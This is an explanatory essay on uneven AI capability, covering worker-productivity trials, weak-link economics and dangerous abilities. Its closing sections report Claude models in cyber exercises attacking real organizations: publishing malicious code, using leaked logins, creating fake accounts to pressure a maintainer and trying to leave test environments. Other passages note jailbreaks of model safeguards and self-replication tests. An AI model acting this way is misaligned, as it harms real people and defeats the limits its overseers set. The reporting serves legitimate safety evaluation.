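Strong and weak consultants both did better on the product tasks with AI, and the weaker half gained more. In their working paper, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) report gains of 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half. These figures compare people's scores with AI to their own earlier scores on a different task. Some people were in the bottom half only because their first attempt went badly, and they would probably have improved without AI, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the halves.

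The quality of the consultants' work also varied more with AI. The standard deviation of the quality scores was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. If AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak consultants, it must also have created new differences, perhaps in how well people used it.

Training raised quality slightly on the product tasks, but trained consultants did 11 points worse than untrained ones on the business case, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the training didn't teach people to recognize a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. It covered effective ways of using the tool, which may have made people more willing to rely on it.

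### A task chosen because GPT-4 failed it

The researchers tested and revised the business case until nobody could solve it by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. They also confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to the product tasks. Because they chose the tasks this way, the experiment can't show how often AI helps or harms consultants in ordinary work. It does show that AI can make skilled people worse at a realistic task in their own field, even when they are free to ignore its answers.

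The harm also depended on how good the consultants were without AI. Since 84% of them could solve the case by themselves, AI could have raised their success rate by at most 16 points but lowered it by much more. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested the opposite situation by giving BCG consultants data-science tasks that they had not learned to do and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Among 573 participants, those with ChatGPT and training did better than the control group on all three tasks, though not as well as expert data scientists.

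Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result among German IT apprentices in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*. They gave randomly chosen members of a group of 673 apprentices access to AI, which raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. Gains tended to be larger where apprentices did worst without AI. So AI can still be worth using on a task it can't do alone, if the person does better with it than without it.

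A leading model of late 2026 could probably solve the BCG case, which requires combining a spreadsheet with clues in a few pages of notes. Such models now complete far longer projects. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as new models come out. But AI would still mislead consultants on other tasks. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), and none met its standard for an employee.

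### Support agents, shopkeepers and office workers

Customer support is the best-known case of AI helping weaker workers most. *Generative AI at work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 agents who answered questions about software. An AI tool suggested replies during each chat. The company gave the tool to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. This comparison is weaker than random assignment, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Most of the gain went to less skilled agents, and the best agents gained very little. The tool was trained on conversations of highly productive agents, so the best agents probably had little to learn from it.

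Among small-business owners in Kenya, AI helped the stronger performers and harmed the weaker ones. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 owners either a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had not changed revenue and profit on average. Among owners who had been doing well, they rose by roughly 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and among those who had been doing badly, they fell by roughly 8 to 10%. The weaker owners had asked about harder problems, which may explain the difference. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, unlike a support agent, who answers similar questions all day and can see at once whether a suggested reply fits.

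In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

A newer experiment found a split like the one in the BCG experiment, but within ordinary office work. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026), 128 employees of a multinational industrial company each did three kinds of task with or without AI: acquiring knowledge, packaging it and creating something new. AI made them faster at all three. It improved the quality of packaging and creation but lowered the quality of knowledge acquisition. This evidence is valuable because the tasks were meant to represent ordinary work, not to defeat the AI. Quality also varied more between workers when they used AI to acquire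 knowledge, as we would expect if some people caught its mistakes and others didn't.

### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

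Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and writing the code by hand. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. They also had years of unwritten knowledge about the code that was hard to give the AI, such as which odd line had to stay so that older files would still work. These findings may not apply to new or unfamiliar projects.

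METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI cut task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore shouldn't be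 used to describe the effect of current tools.

### Can workers tell where the frontier lies?

The original METR trial is unusually good evidence on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will slow down, because they never had to use it. If they had known, they could have done those tasks by hand, and access to AI would have barely slowed them down. They were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect on those times. Poor judgment may not explain the whole slowdown. Some developers may have accepted a slower pace because working with AI felt easier, or used it more than usual because they were in a study.

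People's estimates of how much AI helps them are still much more favorable than the measurements. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different groups, and value isn't the same as speed. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

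The economist Joshua Gans has worked out why it is worth knowing where a model is reliable. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, arranges tasks along a line. The AI knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of a gap. The benefit of using it for a task is

1 − *σ*²/*q*

where *σ*² is the expected squared error and *q* is how much error the user can tolerate. Doing without AI has a benefit of 0. In a gap of length *X*, the average of *σ*² is *X*/6.

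Suppose half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8. The average gap is 5 units, but 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task is in a gap of (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 6.8 units. If *q* is 1, someone who uses AI for everything gets an average benefit of 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13 per task. Someone with the same AI who knows which gaps are short and uses it only there gains 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on a fifth of tasks, or 0.13 per task overall.

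If the AI then learns enough to halve every gap, using it for everything has an average benefit of 0.43, and avoiding the long gaps no longer helps. So with a good enough AI, users don't need to locate the frontier, except in work where even small errors matter. The theoretical model assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real tasks may cluster where training data is plentiful, and users would then run into fewer errors than it predicts.

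Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where an AI is reliable when tasks differ in many ways, because they can infer little about other tasks from its success at one. Evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The German apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more from it, but Brosch and colleagues didn't assign that knowledge at random, so these apprentices may have differed in other ways.

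Experience in the job itself may help more, because someone who hasn't learned to do a task has little basis for judging when the AI has done it badly. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) describes a three-month randomized trial in which AI improved the work of both junior and senior patent lawyers. By the end, senior lawyers who had used AI also showed better judgment than seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain in skill, and more of them got either high or low scores. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that David Autor, an economist who worked on the trial, warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence". Likewise, Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that consultants who had used ChatGPT for data science could answer technical questions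 better without it afterward.

### Short trials of models that companies have replaced

The BCG consultants spent about half an hour on the business case, which is too short to learn from mistakes. In a real project, a colleague or client might also have questioned a wrong recommendation before anyone acted on it. The longer trials in Kenya and with patent lawyers partly avoid this problem, but five months is still short compared with a career. Most of these experiments also measured separate tasks, and working 25% faster on one task doesn't mean that a whole project will finish 25% sooner.

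Results also go out of date before they are published. Almost three years passed between the BCG experiment and its final publication, and the models in METR's first trial are several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that misled those consultants and developers. But people also give newer models harder work, so the share of tasks on which AI misleads them may not have fallen as quickly.

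It is also becoming difficult to find people who will work without AI, so for a pilot in November 2026, METR gave everyone AI and varied only the model. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the recruitment problem and uses recent models, but because it only compares one model with another, it can't reveal tasks on which people would do better without AI.

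## Whole jobs and workflows that depend on their weakest step

Most of the trials with professionals measured one task at a time, but a job links many tasks, and an employer usually needs the finished result. AI can be good at most of these tasks and still be unable to do the job, because the weakest step limits the output or success of the whole.

Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of such projects. To complete 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. An agent that was perfect at 19 steps but got the other one right only 36% of the time would also complete 36% of the projects.

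A slow step can hold back a job in a similar way. If AI makes a share *p* of the working time *s* times faster, the job as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour job 20 times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 27 minutes, but the tenth hour remains, so the whole job takes 1 hour and 27 minutes, about 6.9 times faster than before. Even if the nine hours shrank to nothing, the job would be only 10 times faster.

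These limits don't guarantee anyone's job. A firm that wanted the same amount of work could do it in about one-seventh of the hours, and would need as many people as before only if demand grew about sevenfold.

### Retries, checks and regrouped steps

The 36% figure depends on three assumptions: failures on different steps are unrelated, nobody corrects a mistake, and the work stays divided into the same 20 steps. It changes a great deal when the first two are false.

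| 20 steps, each right 95% of the time on the first attempt | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Unrelated failures, no second attempts | 36% |
| All failures fall on the same projects | 95% |
| No two failures fall on the same project | 0% |
| A checker catches every error and the agent tries that step once more | 95% |
| A checker catches half the errors and the agent tries that step once more | 59% |

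Even a mediocre checker helps more here than a modest gain in ability. Raising the agent's accuracy on each step from 95% to 97%, without checking, would bring the completion rate to only 54%. The speed formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, which is often not the case. If two people work in parallel, speeding up the one who finishes first saves no time.

Firms can also regroup the steps. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyze what happens when AI does several steps in a row. Suppose a job has three steps, and AI is good at the first and third. The middle step takes a person 5 minutes by hand, while fixing the AI's version takes 8. Each handover to the AI also takes the person 10 minutes of briefing and checking. If the person does the middle step, there are two handovers and the job takes 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 minutes. If AI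 does all three steps in a row, there is one handover and the job takes 10 + 8 = 18 minutes. So it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better.

The gain from AI then depends on both how many steps it can do and whether those steps are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues also show that the benefits may not grow steadily as AI improves. In data on existing automation, they find that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones. This fits their theory, but the pattern could also arise because neighboring steps are often similar kinds of work.

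### O-rings and weak links

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a theory of such jobs called the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together, so excellent work on one task can't make up for a zero on another.

When the qualities of tasks multiply, automating some of them also makes the remaining human work more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor making this point in 2015. Suppose two tasks have qualities of 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to an overall quality of 0.40. If a worker raises the second task to 0.9, overall quality rises by 0.05. Once a machine does the first task perfectly, the same improvement adds 0.10.

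Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation* and add that workers can spend the time they save on their other tasks. For example, a worker might have six hours and three tasks, where the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Two hours on each give an output of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of only 1, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and output rises to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, even though the machine does its task half as well as the worker did. Giving the machine a second task, also at a quality of 1, would reduce output to 1 × 1 × 6 = 6.

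Whether to automate one task depends on which others a firm has already automated. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may have to automate several tasks together, and that adoption can come in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly. Workers' income can also rise while they still do the limiting tasks. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up the risk to each task separately, so Gans and Goldfarb conclude that they overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. This conclusion holds only while some limiting task still needs a person.

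The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for such tasks across a whole economy. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the working-paper version, Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks, which delays the largest gains.

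### Average accuracy and a firm's own tasks

A firm that picks an AI system by its benchmark average may not notice its weakest step. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a system makes more errors in use than on a benchmark exactly when a firm's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. If task *i* makes up a share *b* of the benchmark and a share *w* of the firm's work, and the system's error rate on it is *L*, the extra error is

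Σ (*w*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · *L*ᵢ

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that coding agents given tasks by the company's researchers succeeded without human help on 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The agents would score 52% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both tasks. A team with four serving tasks for every monitoring task would see a success rate of about 36%, and a team with the opposite mix about 68%.

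Gans proposes that AI companies publish scores for each category of task, so that firms can weight them to match their own work. This would help if tasks within a category were similar, but a jagged system may do well on one serving task and badly on the next.

Firms could instead learn from experience, but in Gans's mathematical model of a jagged AI, learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations to learn about. Occasional failures are also hard to notice. A step that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row. A manager who tried each of our 20 steps ten times would, on average, see no failures on 12 of them, although the whole process fails 64% of the time.

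A better AI makes fewer errors, but in the same model it doesn't become more even. Gans treats progress as new knowledge scattered at random, which shrinks large and small gaps in the same proportion. This may partly explain why people still run into surprising failures while benchmark scores rise. Developers who aim new training at the largest gaps could do better than the model predicts.

### Research at AI companies

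OpenAI's data also cover longer research tasks. On those that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated unaided success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Because staff choose what to delegate, these figures can't show whether the agents improved or staff got better at delegating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave this warning itself. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If routine tasks rise from a fifth of what staff delegate to half, its success rate will rise from 24% to 45% even if the agent doesn't improve. The figures could also understate improvement, since people tend to delegate harder work as agents get better.

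OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier study with a different subtitle, described research as a loop in which failure at any stage can hold up the rest. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. But they were good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed that kind of help.

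The agents' activity has grown much faster than at least one measure of research. By October, they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a LessWrong comment, Grendel1209 reads OpenAI's charts as showing roughly eight times as much code per contributor but almost no recent growth in experiments per researcher (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026). We would expect this if writing code were no longer the weakest step. The new limit could be researchers' judgment or computing power, which OpenAI calls another constraint on progress. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether the experiments got better.

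Anthropic's figures provide a check on the speed formula. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by how long the work takes people. If that share took no time at all and nothing else changed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR, however, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The two figures can both be right, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and cheaper labor lets a company try things it would otherwise have skipped. The formula applies to a fixed list of tasks, which a research laboratory doesn't have. The Rundown AI adds that METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment and covered clearly defined tasks.

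### More results than people can check

When AI speeds up early stages of research, work can pile up at later ones. The Rundown AI suggests that researchers who delegate more may spend more time setting goals and checking results. At Anthropic, for instance, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If agents finish many such repairs at once, the repairs will have to wait for someone to review them.

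OpenAI's mathematical work shows the burden on checkers. On October 6, 2026, the company released a batch of results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A proof checker can catch such errors in formal mathematics. Most sciences have no equivalent, and testing a hypothesis in a laboratory may take months.

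### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole jobs by giving it 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would pay for the AI's version. Epoch AI puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

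These judgments resemble the O-ring model. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Sehwag of Scale AI gives the example of a beautiful window design that no client would buy because its dimensions are wrong.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. A figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 had circulated in July, but it covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they are probably too low for the best models at the end of the year.

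Part of the improvement came from retries. In the newer tests, a critic agent reviewed the worker agent's output as a demanding client would, and the worker revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that workers overrated their own output and that the critic improved results. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run.

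AI critics still miss many failures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. So people would have rejected at least 65% of what the automated judge accepted. To check a 3D model properly, a judge has to open it in the right program, and agents are bad at that kind of computer use. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. When the checker has the same weakness as the worker, it is much less useful than the table of retries suggests.

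The index also gives some evidence that many projects, long or short, probably fail because they contain a step the agent can't do at all, rather than because small risks add up over many steps. If projects were chains of equally risky steps, an agent that completed 16% of ten-hour projects would complete under 3% of twenty-hour ones, but success did not fall as projects got longer. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, for example, are quick for a professional, but agents still couldn't do them. The pattern is uncertain, though, because there were so few successes and the time a project takes a person is only a rough guide to how many steps it has for an agent.

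AI does better on office work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%, on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take several hours. That test requires documents and spreadsheets rather than animation or 3D design, and it includes newer models, so the higher score doesn't mean the tasks are less complete. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. That score includes partial credit, and none of the newer models Hong tested in November reached the standard for an employee.

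Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that AI can replace a professional. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already found the client, agreed on what to make and collected the files, and any of those steps could be the weakest in a real job.

### When someone fixes the weakest step

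The arithmetic supports Mollick's view that fixing one weakness can suddenly make AI able to do a whole category of work. If an agent gets each of 19 steps right 99% of the time but a 20th step right only 10% of the time, it completes 8% of projects. Raising the weak step to 99% increases that to 82%. In the ten-hour job, making the last hour 20 times faster too would raise the overall speed-up from 6.9 times to 20 times.

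Once the weakest step is fixed, the next-weakest step limits how much the whole project improves. If another of the 20 steps had a success rate of 50%, the same repair would raise the agent's success rate on the whole project from 4% to 41%. Low scores on whole projects and high scores on most steps are therefore both weak evidence of how close automation is. To forecast it, a firm would need the success rate of every step, which few have measured.

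Even in research judgment, people may not keep their advantage over AI. OpenAI's staff complained about their agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

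Sudden advances in particular jobs don't necessarily produce a sudden advance in the economy, because different jobs have different weakest steps and developers won't fix them all at once. Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe past growth this way in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that, within tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labor's. Automation then helps mainly by moving tasks, one after another, from people to machines, which improve faster.

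Forecasts from this approach can be modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion may become detectable only after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. Both sides can agree on how weak links limit growth and still disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and past growth can't settle the question because no economy has yet automated most of its weak links.

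## Dangerous abilities that arrive before general competence

Being bad at one step can keep AI from taking over a whole job, but it offers less protection against harm, because some harms depend mostly on one ability. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in software could help someone break into a hospital's computers even if it can't read a clock. The phrase "not yet human-level" describes a system's average or weakest abilities, so it doesn't rule out danger from the strongest ones.

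Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could put power grids or banks at risk before defenders are ready. They use the term "Golem Problem" for a system that is superhuman in one area but lacks the common sense to operate safely. (In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that carries out orders literally.) Such a system could help people who intend harm, and it might also cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the damage.

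Morris and colleagues also give the main counterargument, that serious attacks rarely depend on one skill. Planning a biological attack or breaking into a network requires reasoning, technical skill and specialist knowledge, and a system that is very weak in some areas will probably get stuck somewhere. It will then need people to fill the gaps, and they may notice what it is doing and stop it. A very jagged system is therefore arguably less likely to escape human control than one that is good at everything.

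This is a good argument about what AI can do alone, but a person who wants to cause harm can supply what the model lacks, such as a plan, money or physical work. Attackers can also tolerate failures that an employer couldn't. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would be useless to an employer, but if an attacker runs it 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Retries don't help if the agent can't do one of the steps at all, and failed attempts may alert the target.

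The jaggedness index is a poor gauge of danger because a model can become more dangerous whether the index rises or falls. The index can rise because a dangerous spike has appeared, or fall because the model's weakest abilities have improved enough for it to carry out complex plans. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both the spikes and the weakest abilities.

### Uneven results in safety tests

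The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers models released up to that October. On open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates scored 38% and the best model scored about 61%. But models still had trouble with the whole process of designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use.

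Results in cybersecurity were just as uneven. One model completed some tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience, but the best models failed about half of the apprentice-level tasks on average. Success rates were also low on two of the three stages AISI reported from a simulated attack. In simplified tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, they did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with later ones.

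These gaps fit the counterargument, but at least one of them soon began to close. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that by the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-stage attack simulations. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year, and two newer models then exceeded both trends.

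AISI has also measured how much a model can help a novice. People without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would succeed with a model. Writing a procedure is only part of doing an experiment, but AISI reports that novices have also succeeded at difficult laboratory work with a model's help.

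The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result is weaker than evidence that the models would help. The companies added these safeguards while leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture.

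People have already tried to combine a model's strengths with their own to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Such cases don't show how much the model added to what these people could do without it.

Developers try to make models refuse such requests, but the safeguards are uneven too. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often weaker. More capable models weren't reliably harder to trick, since differences in general ability accounted for only about 10%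 of the variation in resistance to attack.

### Claude models that attacked real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analyzed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released versions.

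The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which planned to publish malicious code in a public software repository and wait for its fictional target to install it. It spent most of the session trying to upload the code because it first had to open an account. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually uploaded the code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. An ordinary sign-up process delayed a skilled attacker but did not stop it, which is a reason not to rely on a model's weakness at easy tasks for protection.

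The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it recognized the error, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

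A separate incident happened at UK AISI in July 2026, during tests that deliberately gave agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took a couple of such actions. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

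### Poor judgment or misalignment

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents also showed misalignment, meaning that the models didn't reliably behave as their developer intended. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

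Mythos 5 could usually recognize signs of a real system. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the attack by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model clearly identified only about 1% as real during the attack. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because nobody had asked the model the question during the attack, and its written reasoning didn't address it for 27% of the results. But the reasoning attributed 72% of the results to the simulation, so the model must have attributed at least half of all the results to the simulation even though the copies judged those same results to be real.

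In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether stronger evidence would change the model's behavior by going back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and making the internet look more obviously real. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

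Mythos 5 therefore had much of the knowledge it needed but did not act on it. Models that recommended walking to the car wash often failed in a similar way, though with trivial consequences. Opus 4.7's failure looks more like poor judgment. The model never properly checked whether it had permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission.

Some facts favor a more innocent explanation for both models, that they believed they were in a simulation. They had been told they had no internet access, and many of their training tasks really were simulations, so this assumption had usually been correct. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. But a mistaken belief can't explain everything. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026)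 recreated the AISI test as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

The incidents are best understood as partly misalignment and partly high skill combined with poor judgment, in proportions that differ between models. If models only lack the skill to recognize a real system, more capable ones might not have the problem, but if they recognize it and carry on, developers have to change the models' behavior.

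There is some evidence that training can do this. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises designed to teach limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for stopping. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that version averaged 2.8 and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early exercises of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake.

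Anthropic also built two simulations based on the incidents. In one, the model had to retrieve hidden data, as in the original exercises. In the other, it was given a coding task that it couldn't finish without going outside its test environment.

| September 2026 | Did something severely harmful | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
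| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

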